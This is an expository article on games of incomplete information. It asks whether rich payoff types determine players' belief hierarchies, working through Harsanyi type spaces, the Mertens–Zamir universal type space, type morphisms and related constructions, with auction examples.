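# Do Rich Payoff Types Determine Belief Hierarchies? Richness Conditions in Mertens–Zamir Type Spaces

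## Payoff types, belief hierarchies and the several meanings of richness

A *game of incomplete information* is one in which the players do not all know what the outcomes are worth to one another. The usual example is an auction, in which each bidder knows what the object is worth to her but has to guess what it is worth to her rivals. To describe such a game, a theorist has to specify what each player wants and believes. A bidder's *payoff type* is what she knows about her own payoffs. Her beliefs come in layers, because to predict her rivals' bids she must also consider what they believe about her, and what they think she believes about them. Her *belief hierarchy* is the full sequence of these layers.

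A rich set of payoff types does not determine belief hierarchies. Two bidders with the same payoff type can believe different things about their rivals, and every payoff possibility that a modeller adds gives the players one more thing to be unsure about, so more hierarchies are possible. The converse, that the hierarchy determines the payoff type, also fails in general, although it holds in some widely used models. Theorems in this field often do use a richness assumption, roughly that the model leaves few possibilities out, to show that something else is unique, and what that is depends on what the theorist means by "rich".

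### States, types and beliefs

A *state of nature* is a full description of the payoff facts that players may be uncertain about, and Θ is the set of all such states. If two bidders each have a private value for a painting, a state of nature is a pair of values. If they are bidding for drilling rights on the same tract of land, the state also has to include the amount of oil in the ground, which neither knows. Player i's payoff type θ_i covers only what i knows about her own payoffs, such as her value for the painting.

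A *first-order belief* is a probability distribution over Θ. A *second-order belief* is a joint probability distribution over Θ and the other players' first-order beliefs, and each later order adds the others' beliefs of the previous order. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, give the standard reason for going beyond first-order beliefs: a player cares what the others will do, which depends on what they believe about the state of nature, and they are also trying to predict her.

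The words "taken together" matter, as an example from Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, shows. Two players each pick heads or tails and want to match. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to pick heads or tails, and also equally likely to expect heads or tails. These two beliefs don't determine whether player 1 thinks player 2 is rational. Player 1 might think player 2 picks heads exactly when expecting heads, which is rational, or exactly when expecting tails, which is not. Only a joint distribution over actions and expectations settles it. The beliefs in this example are about actions, but the point also applies to payoffs. Theorists also require the layers to be *coherent*, which means that if we ignore the part of a player's second-order belief that concerns other people's beliefs, what remains is her first-order belief.

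Nobody can write out an infinite list of distributions one by one. The economist John Harsanyi found a way round this in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), what bothered Harsanyi was the "infinite regress of reciprocal expectations". The solution was the *type space*. It has a set of types for each player, and each type carries a payoff type and a single probability distribution over the state of nature and the other players' types. The hierarchy is already implicit in that one distribution. Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, gives the formulas for getting it out. For two players, let p(θ, s | t) be the probability that type t attaches to the state being θ and the other player being of type s. Then:

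- First-order belief: h¹(θ | t) = Σ p(θ, s | t), summing over all types s of the other player.
- Second-order belief: h²(θ, b | t) = Σ p(θ, s | t), summing only over those types s whose first-order belief is b.

We compute second-order beliefs by grouping the other player's types by their first-order beliefs and adding up the probability in each group. For third-order beliefs, we group the types by their second-order beliefs, and so on.

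A type in this sense represents both what a player knows about her payoffs and what she believes. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, remarks that in economic models it is often unclear whether types represent only private information or also beliefs that go beyond it. The two are hard to distinguish in a model with one type per value.

### Two bidders with one value and two hierarchies

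Take two bidders, each of whom values an object at either 1 or 2. Call a bidder with value 1 type L and a bidder with value 2 type H. It is common knowledge that nature draws the pair of types with these probabilities:

| | Bidder 2 is L | Bidder 2 is H |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 is L | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bidder 1 is H | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If bidder 1 is type H, the cells in her row add up to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the cell where the rival is also H is 0.4. So she assigns probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the rival having value 2 and 0.2 to the rival having value 1. This is her whole first-order belief, because she already knows her own value. By the same calculation, type L assigns 0.8 to the rival having value 1 and 0.2 to the rival having value 2.

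At the second order, H assigns probability 0.8 to a rival of type H, who has value 2 and believes with probability 0.8 that she is H. She assigns the remaining 0.2 to a rival of type L, who has value 1 and believes with probability only 0.2 that she is H. The rivals who expect a high-value opponent are therefore the ones with high values themselves. At the third order, she assigns 0.8 to a rival with value 2 who holds the second-order belief just described, and 0.2 to a rival with value 1 who holds L's second-order belief. The same two weights recur at every order, so four numbers in a table are enough to generate an infinite hierarchy for each type.

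In this model value 2 always comes with one hierarchy and value 1 with another. It is a *naive type space*, which has exactly one type, and so one belief, for each payoff type. The modeller assumed this link between payoff types and beliefs, and also assumed that it is common knowledge among the players. Someone who worked only with such models could easily mistake the link for a general result. Bergemann and Morris (2005) criticize this practice in *Robust Mechanism Design*, writing that the theory of designing auctions and similar institutions "assumes too much common knowledge of the environment", and they use richer type spaces instead.

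Adding one type is enough to break the link between payoff types and belief hierarchies. Let H' be a bidder with value 2 who has the same belief as L, giving probability 0.8 to the rival being L and 0.2 to the rival being H. The beliefs of L and H are unchanged, so neither gives H' any probability. In her first-order belief, H' gives probability 0.2 to the rival having value 2, whereas H gives it 0.8. In her second-order belief, H' gives probability 0.8 to the rival having value 1 and believing with probability 0.2 that she has value 2, and probability 0.2 to the rival having value 2 and believing with probability 0.8 that she has value 2. H and H' therefore have the same payoff type, but their belief hierarchies differ from the first order upwards.

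H' could be an ordinary collector who loves the painting as much as H does but has heard that the other collector has little enthusiasm for it. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) also allows agents with the same payoff type to hold different beliefs. In its model, agents learn their payoff types and then each choose a signal to observe, and their beliefs depend on what the signal turns out to be. The set of payoff types is therefore not enough to describe what the agents believe when they enter the mechanism.

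H and H' also bid differently because their beliefs differ. An action is a *best reply* to a belief if no other action has a higher expected payoff under that belief. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, rivals with value 1 bid 0.8, and rivals with value 2 bid 1.2. A bidder with value 2 can bid 1 or 1.5. A bid of 1.5 always wins and gives her a profit of 0.5. A bid of 1 gives her a profit of 1 if it wins, but it wins only against a rival with value 1. H believes her rival has value 1 with probability 0.2, so her expected profit from bidding 1 is 0.2 and her best reply is to bid 1.5. H' assigns this probability 0.8, so her expected profit from bidding 1 is 0.8 and that bid is her best reply. A seller who knew only that both women valued the object at 2 could not predict their bids.

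Neither L nor H thinks H' could exist, but a small change to the example removes this objection. Suppose nature draws a low or high signal for each bidder, with the same four probabilities as in the table. A bidder with a high signal always has value 2 and is type H. A bidder with a low signal has value 1 with probability 0.9 (type L) and value 2 with probability 0.1 (type H'), independently of everything else. H' now occurs with probability 0.05, and everyone knows it. A bidder's signal is her only information about her rival, so L and H' hold identical beliefs: 0.72 on L, 0.08 on H' and 0.20 on H. They therefore assign probability 0.28 to the rival having value 2, while type H assigns 0.82. All the beliefs now come from one shared probability distribution, and bidders with value 2 can still have either of two belief hierarchies.

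The same example refutes the reverse claim, since L and H' have the same hierarchy but different values. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) give an even simpler case in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*. They split a bidder's type into a *preference type*, her value, and a *belief type*, her probability distribution over the other bidders' types. If two bidders draw their values independently, a bidder's own value gives her no information about her rival. She therefore holds the same belief whatever her value is, and all the payoff types share a single hierarchy.

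If a bidder's hierarchy includes her certainty about her own value, it trivially reveals her payoff type. The interesting question is whether her beliefs about other people also reveal it. In the *universal type space*, which Mertens and Zamir constructed in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985) to contain every coherent hierarchy, they do not, because any value can occur with any belief about the others.

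### What theorists mean by "rich"

The simplest meaning of richness is that Θ has many elements. If Θ had only one, everybody would be certain of it, certain that everybody else was certain, and so on, so there would be exactly one hierarchy. With two states, there are infinitely many. Gossner and Veiel point out that a first-order belief can then be any number between 0 and 1, and a second-order belief is a joint probability distribution over the states of nature and that interval.

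*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) uses richness in a different sense. Its assumption, *payoff richness*, is that every action of every player is strictly dominant in some state of nature. An action is *strictly dominant* if it gives the player a higher payoff than any of her other actions, whatever the other players do. Payoff richness has little to do with the number of states. Suppose a seller offers each of two people a copy of a print at a price of 1.5. If values can be 1 or 2, buying is strictly dominant at value 2 (a gain of 0.5 rather than 0) and declining is strictly dominant at value 1, so two values per person are enough. If values can be anything from 1 to 1.4, there is a continuum of states but buying is never dominant, so the assumption fails.

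An action is *rationalizable* for a player if she could defend it while believing that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. Weinstein and Yildiz use payoff richness to show that, for any rationalizable action of any type, there is another type with almost the same beliefs, up to any chosen order, for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. Their argument replaces one belief hierarchy with a nearby one, so it needs many hierarchies and would be impossible if rich payoffs left only one.

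Richness can also be a property of the type space. Dekel and Siniscalchi ask whether some type structure is rich enough to allow for all possible beliefs, in three versions: whether it generates every hierarchy, whether every other structure fits inside it, and whether every possible belief about the basic facts and the others' types is held by some type. A structure that meets the last condition is *complete*. The small space with L and H is far from complete, since no type in it thinks the rival equally likely to have either value, and adding H' does not make it complete. Dekel and Siniscalchi assume that the sets of types are compact, that beliefs vary continuously with the type, and that no types are redundant. Under these assumptions, the three conditions are equivalent, and the set of all coherent hierarchies satisfies them.

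Two types of a player are *redundant* if they have the same payoff type and the same belief hierarchy. Unless redundant types are ruled out, there cannot be a unique structure. *Hierarchies of Belief and Interim Rationalizability* (Ely and Pęski 2006) gives an example with two states, +1 and −1, and two players, each of whom has two types, also +1 and −1. All four pairs of types are equally likely, and the state is the product of the two types. Each type of each player assigns probability 1/2 to each state, knows that the other player does too, and so on at every higher order. A second type space, with one type per player who assigns probability 1/2 to each state, generates the same hierarchy. Without redundant types there can be a single largest structure, but it contains every hierarchy, so its uniqueness does not single one out.

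Finally, the players may have many things to hold beliefs about, which matters for the reverse claim, that beliefs determine payoff types. Suppose the two bidders with independent values, whose beliefs so far don't reveal their values, are also uncertain whether the resale market is strong. Bidders with value 2 think it is strong with probability 0.7, and bidders with value 1 with probability 0.3. An observer who learned a bidder's belief about the resale market could now infer her value. The more such facts there are, the more of a coincidence it seems for two payoff types to agree about all of them. The property that a player's belief about the others reveals her own payoff type with probability one is called *beliefs-determine-preferences*. In *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, Neeman (2004) found that a set of well-known results, in which a seller leaves bidders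 with almost none of the gains from their private information, relies on this property without stating it.

But the beliefs need not differ. A type like H' can also share L's belief about the resale market, and about any other fact the modeller adds. The most one can hope for is that such shared beliefs are rare, so that their absence is *generic*, and the literature is divided on whether they are rare. According to *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), Heifetz and Neeman used a measure-theoretic criterion, under which models where beliefs determine preferences are a negligible share of those the universal type space allows. Chen and Xiong (2013) instead asked whether a mechanism that works for one probability distribution still works for all those close to it, and reached a result in favour of genericity.

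| What is rich | What it supposedly makes unique | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| The set of payoff states: Θ has many elements | The belief hierarchy of each payoff type | No. H and H' share a value and have different hierarchies, and more states mean more hierarchies. |
| Dominance: every action is strictly dominant in some state | The rationalizable action | Yes, for some hierarchy close to the original one (Weinstein and Yildiz). |
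| The set of types: some type holds every possible belief | The type structure | Yes, given compactness, continuity and no redundant types (Dekel and Siniscalchi). |
| The objects of belief: players have many facts to hold beliefs about | The payoff type that goes with a given belief | Not always. Whether it usually does depends on the meaning of "generic". |

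## 1967–1993: From Harsanyi's types to the universal type space

Until the 1960s, game theorists worked almost entirely on games whose rules and payoffs all the players know. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this on the infinite regress of expectations described earlier. The regress gets worse with more players. In a game of five, each player has to form 4 first-order expectations about the others' payoffs and 16 second-order ones. Harsanyi thought a model listing every order of expectation was possible, since Robert Aumann had shown how to handle the mathematics of distributions over distributions, but he expected it to be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

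Harsanyi's paper illustrates his solution with two firms competing on price. Neither firm knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other has found out about it. Harsanyi replaced this situation with a game that opens with four random draws, two for each firm. One sets the firm's costs and resources, and the other sets how much information it gets about its competitor. Each firm sees only its own two draws, but both know the joint probability distribution of all four. The infinite list of expectations is no longer an input to the model, because a firm can calculate any item on the list from its own draws and the joint distribution.

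A firm's type consists of the two draws it sees. Harsanyi wrote a type as c_i = (a_i, b_i), where a_i is what player i privately knows about payoffs and b_i describes i's beliefs. The set of possible types is the product C_i = A_i × B_i, so any payoff information can in principle go with any beliefs. Harsanyi's definition doesn't require a link between the two, but the joint distribution can create one, as it would if low-cost firms always had good information about their competitors.

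Harsanyi also explained why it is enough to let players be uncertain about payoffs. Suppose an army doesn't know whether the enemy has a certain weapon. We can treat the weapon as available in every state, but give its use a payoff so low in the states where the enemy lacks it that the enemy would never choose it. Uncertainty about a player's available actions then becomes uncertainty about her payoffs, so a state of nature in Θ only has to describe payoffs.

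The formulas given earlier let us derive a hierarchy from a type. De Vito (2010), in *Three Essays on Epistemic Game Theory*, observes that Harsanyi left open the opposite problem of building a type space from hierarchies. Any type space one writes down includes some hierarchies and leaves out others, and Harsanyi did not show that any type space could contain them all. Hellwig (2016), in *A Homeomorphism Theorem for the Universal Type Space*, points out that types are also circular, because a player's type is a belief about other players' types, which are in turn beliefs about hers. Hierarchies avoid this circularity because each order of belief refers only to lower orders. However, standard decision theory uses a single probability distribution for each player, and an infinite list of them has no obvious use there.

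Mertens and Zamir dealt with both problems in 1985 by using the hierarchies themselves as the types. Heifetz, in *The Bayesian Formulation of Incomplete Information*, also credits Armbruster and Böge, and Böge and Eisele, with earlier constructions of this kind.

### Building a hierarchy one order at a time

Take two companies bidding for a tract of land, and let Θ contain just two states, oil and no oil. For the moment, neither bidder has any private payoff information. Write Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over a set X. Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, lays out the construction as follows:

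- A first-order belief δ¹ is a member of Δ(Θ). With two states it is one number, the probability of oil.
- A second-order belief δ² is a member of Δ(Θ × Δ(Θ)). It is a joint distribution over the state and the rival's first-order belief.
- A third-order belief δ³ is a member of Δ(Θ × Δ(Θ) × Δ(Θ × Δ(Θ))). It also covers the rival's second-order belief.

In general, let X₀ = Θ and let X_k = X_{k−1} × Δ(X_{k−1}). The belief of order k, written δᵏ, is a distribution over X_{k−1}, and a hierarchy is an infinite sequence (δ¹, δ², δ³, …).

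Suppose bidder 1 thinks that her rival has seen a geological survey. If the survey was encouraging, the rival gives oil probability 0.9, and if it was discouraging, 0.3. Her second-order belief could be this:

| | Rival gives oil 0.9 | Rival gives oil 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No oil | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The top row adds up to 0.6, so this second-order belief already gives oil a probability of 0.6. If her first-order belief gave it 0.7, she would hold two different probabilities for the same event. The coherence condition rules this out by requiring that the marginal of δᵏ on X_{k−2} be δᵏ⁻¹ for every k ≥ 2. The *marginal* is the distribution left after summing the probabilities over the newest layer of beliefs.

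Coherence allows many second-order beliefs for the same first-order belief. A bidder who gives oil probability 0.6 could be certain that her rival gives it probability q, for any q between 0 and 1. She would put 0.6 on the combination of oil and q, and 0.4 on the combination of no oil and q. Every choice of q gives a coherent second-order belief, and so do all mixtures of these. Heifetz proves that a player can always extend her beliefs by one more order, and usually in many ways. The proof fixes an arbitrary state, say oil, and forms a second-order belief by making the player certain that the others are certain of oil. To form a third-order belief, she takes the first-order beliefs she thinks the others may have and supposes that they extend them in the same way. This method works at every order, but other extensions are usually possible because the others need not be certain of oil, or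 of any state.

### From an infinite list to one distribution

To turn a hierarchy into a type, we need a single distribution over the state and the rival's whole hierarchy. Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a standard result in probability theory, provides one. For example, suppose we assign probabilities to the results of the first toss of a coin, the first two tosses, the first three, and so on. If these assignments agree with one another, exactly one distribution over infinite sequences of tosses fits them all.

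Orders of belief take the place of tosses here. Bidder 1's third-order belief assigns a probability to the event that there is oil and the rival's first two orders of belief fall in some given range. Her tenth-order belief also assigns this event a probability, and coherence guarantees that the two probabilities are equal, a step Hellwig writes out in full. Every event that concerns only finitely many orders of the rival's beliefs therefore has a single probability, and by the theorem these probabilities extend in exactly one way to events about the entire hierarchy.

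Unfortunately, the distribution we get this way can give weight to rivals who are incoherent. Bidder 1 might be coherent herself and still give probability 0.1 to a rival whose first-order belief puts oil at 0.3 and whose second-order belief implies 0.5. No single distribution represents that rival's beliefs, so she isn't a type in Harsanyi's sense. In 1993 Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, removed such cases by imposing common knowledge of coherency. Each player is coherent, is certain that the others are, is certain that they are certain of this, and so on. To write this down, let T¹ be the set of coherent hierarchies, and let f(t) be the distribution that the extension theorem assigns to hierarchy t. Then:

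- T² contains the hierarchies t in T¹ for which f(t) gives probability 1 to the rival's hierarchy being in T¹.
- T³ contains those for which f(t) gives probability 1 to the rival's hierarchy being in T², and so on.
- T* contains the hierarchies that belong to all of these sets.

Mertens and Zamir had used a different method, requiring coherence at each order so that a player's beliefs never covered incoherent rivals. De Vito proves that the two methods produce the same set of hierarchies, but argues that the second is still needed because, without compactness (a condition explained below), the set T* could be empty. That worry seems misplaced. A bidder might be certain that there is oil, certain that her rival is certain of it, and so on at every order. She is coherent, and so is everyone she considers possible, so her hierarchy passes the test at every step. T* contains a hierarchy like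 hers for each state in Θ.

The main result is a *homeomorphism*, which is a one-to-one matching between two sets that leaves nothing out on either side and is continuous in both directions. Writing T*_i for player i's hierarchies and T*_{−i} for those of the other players, it is:

**T*_i ≅ Δ(Θ × T*_{−i})**

Each hierarchy of player i therefore corresponds to one probability distribution over the state and the others' hierarchies. This makes the circularity in Harsanyi's definition harmless, because we can define the hierarchies without mentioning types and then use them as types. Conversely, every such distribution corresponds to some hierarchy of player i, so T* is complete in the sense introduced earlier. A single type space in Harsanyi's framework can hold every hierarchy that satisfies common certainty of coherence.

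Any other type space can be mapped into T* by sending each type to the hierarchy it generates, which Oyama calls its explicit type. The image is *belief-closed*, meaning that each type in it is certain that the other players' types are in it too. The art collectors L and H from the earlier example become two points for each bidder, and these points form a belief-closed set because neither type gives any probability to a rival outside it. H', who has H's value and L's beliefs, is a third point in T*. A modeller who uses only L and H has picked a small part of T* that leaves out H', without showing that H' is impossible.

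Brandenburger and Dekel show that once the description of the world includes the players' hierarchies, we don't need a separate assumption that the players all know the type space and which belief each type has. Someone who knows what a hierarchy is can work out what a player with that hierarchy believes, so there is no further fact about the model for the players to know.

The continuity in the theorem depends on which hierarchies count as close. Mertens and Zamir used the product topology, under which hierarchies converge when their beliefs converge at each finite order separately. Two hierarchies can therefore be very close even if their millionth-order beliefs are far apart. Hellwig shows that the homeomorphism also holds under the stricter uniform weak topology, which requires beliefs at all orders to be close at once. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about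 the sizes of infinite sets. The choice between the two topologies does not affect which hierarchies exist, but it greatly affects whether players with close hierarchies behave alike.

### What the three constructions assume

The three papers make different technical assumptions about Θ. Mertens and Zamir assumed that it is *compact*. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. The painting's possible values form a compact set if they range from 0 to 1 million dollars, with both ends included, but not if they have no upper limit.

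Brandenburger and Dekel assumed that Θ is *Polish*, meaning that we can measure distances in it, no limit points are missing, and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every other point. The whole real line is Polish, so values no longer need an upper limit. They describe their construction as elementary and as complementary to that of Mertens and Zamir. It is simpler partly because they did not need to prove that every finite list of beliefs has an extension. Mertens and Zamir had proved this with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which shows that an extension exists but not how to find one.

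Heifetz weakened the assumption on Θ further, requiring only that it be a *Hausdorff* space, in which any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The motivating example is a game in which the players are uncertain about a number between 0 and 1, and a public signal tells them that it lies in some subset S. If S consists of the fractions, for instance, it is neither compact nor Polish, yet the players clearly have beliefs about the number. In exchange for the weaker assumption, Heifetz requires beliefs to be *regular*, meaning that every event contains a compact set with almost the same probability. Every belief on a Polish space is regular, so this result covers the one by Brandenburger and Dekel.

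The extension theorem can fail without the restriction on beliefs. Heifetz cites a counterexample by Andersen and Jessen in which the measures are not regular. When the theorem fails, a coherent hierarchy may not correspond to any single distribution, and later work found coherent hierarchies that don't.

None of this affects whether payoffs determine beliefs. A finite Θ satisfies all three sets of assumptions, and one, two or three states are enough to show every step of the answer.

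### One state, two states, three states

In this construction, a Θ with one element allows only one hierarchy. Δ(Θ) is then a single point, so Θ × Δ(Θ) is too, and the same holds at every later order. This is the case of complete information, and T* contains a single hierarchy only when Θ has one element.

With two states, Δ(Θ) is the interval from 0 to 1, and second-order beliefs are distributions over two copies of it, one for each state. There are too many of these to describe with a finite list of numbers. Even a bidder who is certain there is oil can have any belief about what her rival thinks.

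Adding a third state, gas, preserves all the old hierarchies, because a belief about oil and no oil is also a belief about the three states that gives gas probability zero. In these hierarchies, everyone is certain there is no gas, certain that everyone is certain of this, and so on. The third state also adds many new hierarchies. Some belong to bidders who think there may be gas, and others belong to bidders who are certain there is none but suspect that their rival thinks there may be some.

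Enlarging Θ always adds hierarchies, since the new set strictly contains the old one. But the set has the same cardinality with two states as with 200, equal to that of the real numbers. Neither comparison supports the idea that a richer Θ makes the hierarchy unique.

### Players who know their own payoffs

So far the types have carried no payoff information. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, notes that this amounts to assuming it is common knowledge that players have no information on payoffs. A bidder in such a model can be certain that a painting is worth 2 to her, but this is only a belief and could be wrong. To ask which hierarchies go with which payoff type, we need a model in which players know their payoff types.

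Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a general construction. Each player has a *partition* of the states of nature, which puts each state in exactly one group. She learns which group contains the true state, and that group is her payoff type θ_i. For example, if a state is a pair of values, the payoff type of a collector who knows that her own value is 2 is the set of pairs in which she has value 2. H_i(θ_i) is the set of hierarchies that a player can have when her payoff type is θ_i. Her first-order belief has to be a distribution over the states in θ_i, and at higher orders she can only consider combinations of states and rivals' beliefs in which each rival's beliefs fit that rival's own information. A universal type is then a pair (θ_i, ζ_i), where ζ_i is a hierarchy in H_i(θ_i).

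Consider first the case in which payoff information has a *product structure*. For two players this means that Θ = Θ₁ × Θ₂, so any payoff type of player 1 can occur with any payoff type of player 2. Leave aside player 1's certainty about her own payoffs, and look only at her beliefs about player 2:

1. Her first-order belief can be any distribution over Θ₂, whatever her own payoff type is, because knowing θ₁ doesn't exclude any element of Θ₂.
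2. Her second-order belief can be any coherent distribution over Θ₂ and player 2's first-order beliefs. Those are distributions over Θ₁, and player 2 may hold any of them, including mistaken ones.
3. The same is true at each later order. Player 1's actual payoff type never restricts what she can believe about player 2.

The set of possible hierarchies about the other player is therefore the same for every payoff type. If we call it B₁ for player 1 and B₂ for player 2, the universal type space is:

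**T*₁ = Θ₁ × B₁, where B₁ ≅ Δ(Θ₂ × B₂)**

Since this is a full product, each payoff type appears with each hierarchy in B₁. For any belief b about the rival, both (1, b) and (2, b) are types of a collector whose value may be 1 or 2. H' is the pair of value 2 and L's belief. The result also holds if there is something that neither player knows, such as the amount of oil in the ground. We add a set Θ₀ of its possible values, and B₁ becomes Δ(Θ₀ × Θ₂ × B₂).

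Many hierarchies are possible even when only one value is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that collector 2 has value 1, and only collector 1's value is in doubt. Collector 1 then has no first-order uncertainty. But collector 2 can assign any probability between 0 and 1 to collector 1 having value 2, and collector 1 can have any belief about that probability. Each of collector 1's values is therefore still compatible with infinitely many hierarchies, and so is collector 2's only value.

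Payoff information can also lack a product structure, which rules out some of the pairs. Suppose the painting is one half of a diptych, and everybody knows that at least one of the two collectors owns the other half and so has value 2. The collectors can't both have value 1, so a collector with value 1 knows that her rival has value 2 and can't give any weight to a rival with value 1. A collector with value 2 can give weight to a rival with value 1, but she must believe that such a rival is certain of facing someone with value 2.

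The restriction is strongest if the two values are always equal, for example because both collectors would resell the painting at the same price and both know the price. Here is what each arrangement allows for collector 1, with her own value written first in each pair:

| Pairs of values that can occur | Hierarchies if her value is 1 | Hierarchies if her value is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2) | Infinitely many, with any belief about the rival | Infinitely many, with the same beliefs about the rival |
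| (1,2), (2,1), (2,2) | Infinitely many, all certain that the rival has value 2 | Infinitely many, with any first-order belief about the rival's value |
| (1,1), (2,2) | One | One |

With equal values, the payoff type determines the hierarchy even though there is more than one payoff type. Each collector can infer the whole state from her own value, and both know this. If the resale price is 2, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on, so they have nothing left to hold different beliefs about. Each possible price is therefore like the one-state case, and this would still be true with a hundred more prices.

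The same reasoning shows that, for finite Θ, a payoff type determines its hierarchy exactly when the players' information makes the state common knowledge. In that case, only one belief is possible at each order. Otherwise, either the player can't tell some states apart and can hold different first-order beliefs, or she knows the state but another player can't tell it from some other state. In the second case, the other player can hold different first-order beliefs, so the first player can hold different second-order beliefs about them. For example, the value-1 collector in the diptych example has infinitely many possible hierarchies because she knows both values but her rival doesn't.

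Leaving a pair of values out of Θ is different from giving it a low or zero probability. In the example with L and H, high values tended to go together because of the probabilities in the table, and a modeller could raise the correlation until L was certain of facing L and H of facing H. In the resulting naive type space, each collector would be sure of her rival's value, as in the resale example. But as long as Θ contains all four pairs of values, the universal type space still has a collector with value 2 who is certain that her rival has value 1. The modeller's choice of beliefs excludes her only from the naive type space. In the resale example, including her would require adding a state to Θ.

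## 1996–2025: Which conditions make the universal structure exist and be unique

For a given Θ and a given set of players, any two universal type spaces are the same apart from the labels on the types, so theorists are right to speak of *the* universal type space. Only the space as a whole is unique, and it contains every coherent hierarchy.

### Comparing type spaces

To say that one type space contains another, we need a way of matching their types. Write β_i(t_i) for the probability distribution that type t_i of player i holds over the state of nature and the other players' types. A *type morphism* φ leaves the state of nature alone and matches each type in one space with a type of the same player in another, so that

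**β′_i(φ_i(t_i))(E) = β_i(t_i)(φ⁻¹(E))**

for every event E in the second space. The set φ⁻¹(E) contains everything that φ moves into E. The formula therefore requires the new type to give E the same probability that the old type gave to everything that ends up in E.

Suppose one modeller describes the two art collectors with the types L and H. A second modeller also records whether a collector with value 2 was born on an odd or an even day, which splits H into H-odd and H-even. In the second model, L assigns probability 0.8 to a rival of type L and 0.1 to each of the other two types. H-odd and H-even both assign 0.2 to L and 0.4 to each of the other two. The map that keeps L and sends both H-odd and H-even to H is a type morphism from the second model to the first. The probabilities fit because H assigns 0.8 to a rival of type H, and H-odd and H-even each assign 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 to the two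 types that become H.

No type morphism goes the other way. If we match H with H-odd for both collectors, the formula fails, because H-odd gives probability 0.4 to a rival of type H-even and nothing in the first model corresponds to such a rival. Yet H, H-odd and H-even all have the same belief hierarchy, since birthdays don't affect anybody's value or beliefs about values. Anyone comparing only hierarchies would conclude that each model contains the other. De Vito (2023) points out in *Complete conditional type structures* that, in general, every type morphism preserves hierarchies, but a map can preserve hierarchies without being a type morphism. The difference matters only when the target space has redundant types, at least under standard measurability conditions.

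A structure is *terminal* if every other structure on the same Θ maps into it, but authors disagree about what kind of map this requires. De Vito asks only that the map preserve hierarchies, so that the terminal structure contains every hierarchy. A stricter definition requires a type morphism. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, add uniqueness, calling a type space *universal* if every type space on the same Θ has exactly one type morphism into it.

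With this definition, uniqueness takes only a few lines to prove. Let U and V be two universal type spaces:

1. Because V is universal, there is a type morphism φ from U to V. Because U is universal, there is a type morphism ψ from V to U.
2. Applying φ and then ψ gives a type morphism from U to itself.
3. The identity map, which leaves every type where it is, is also a type morphism from U to itself.
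4. Only one type morphism leads from U to U, so φ followed by ψ is the identity. By the same reasoning, so is ψ followed by φ.

Each map undoes the other, so U and V are *isomorphic*, meaning that they differ only in their labels.

The argument depends on the word "exactly". De Vito describes an example of Friedenberg's with a single state of nature and two players, Ann and Bob. Ann has two types, t′ and t″, and Bob has one type, who is certain that Ann is t′. Every type space on this Θ has a type morphism into the example that maps all of Ann's types to t′. But the example has two type morphisms into itself, one that maps t″ to itself and one that maps t″ to t′, so it is terminal but not universal. The structure with one type per player is also terminal, and it is not isomorphic to the example.

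The proof does not refer to payoffs. It works whether Θ has one element or infinitely many, and whether or not any action is dominant. Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, notes that the result is a standard fact of category theory. Richer payoffs change which structure is universal, because they change Θ.

### Coherent beliefs that belong to no type

The proof shows that there is at most one universal type space, but it does not show that one exists. The constructions described so far all use topological assumptions about Θ to turn a coherent hierarchy into a single distribution. Heifetz and Samet, who had a working paper on the question by June 1996, asked what happens without these assumptions. They required only that Θ be a *measurable space*, a set together with a list of the events that can have probabilities.

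The old method then breaks down. Probabilities are normally *countably additive*, meaning that the probability that one of a sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the sequence is infinite. So if a sequence of events shrinks to nothing, their probabilities shrink to zero. Guarino (2022), in *Topology-Free Type Structures with Conditioning Events*, connects the breakdown to a well-known failure of Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a failure that is easier to understand in a setting without players.

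There is a shrinking sequence of sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … of numbers between 0 and 1 such that no number belongs to all of them, yet any ordinary event containing one of them has probability 1 under the uniform distribution. Nobody can write such sets down explicitly. Suppose we draw a number uniformly from A_n and write it down n times. Because the sets shrink, the first entry belongs to A₁, the second to A₂, and so on. This gives a distribution over lists of length n, and the distributions for different n agree with one another. If a single distribution over infinite lists fitted them all, then with probability 1 every entry would be the same number. That number would have to belong to every A_n, which is impossible, so no such distribution exists.

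In a companion paper, *Coherent Beliefs Are Not Always Types* (1999), Heifetz and Samet construct a measurable space Θ and a coherent hierarchy with the same defect, with orders of belief in place of the entries in the list. The player's beliefs are consistent at every finite order, but some decreasing sequence of events, each about finitely many orders of belief, has an empty intersection even though the events' probabilities stay above a fixed positive number. No countably additive distribution can represent these beliefs, so no type in any type space has this hierarchy.

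The set of all coherent hierarchies is therefore too large to be a type space in this setting. Heifetz and Samet get round the problem by collecting types that already exist:

1. They define a language. Its basic sentences are events in Θ, such as "collector 1 has value 2". We can form new sentences with "not" and "and", and by writing "player i gives probability at least p to e", where e is any sentence.
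2. For each type in each type space, they list all the sentences about that player's beliefs that are true. This list is the type's *description*.
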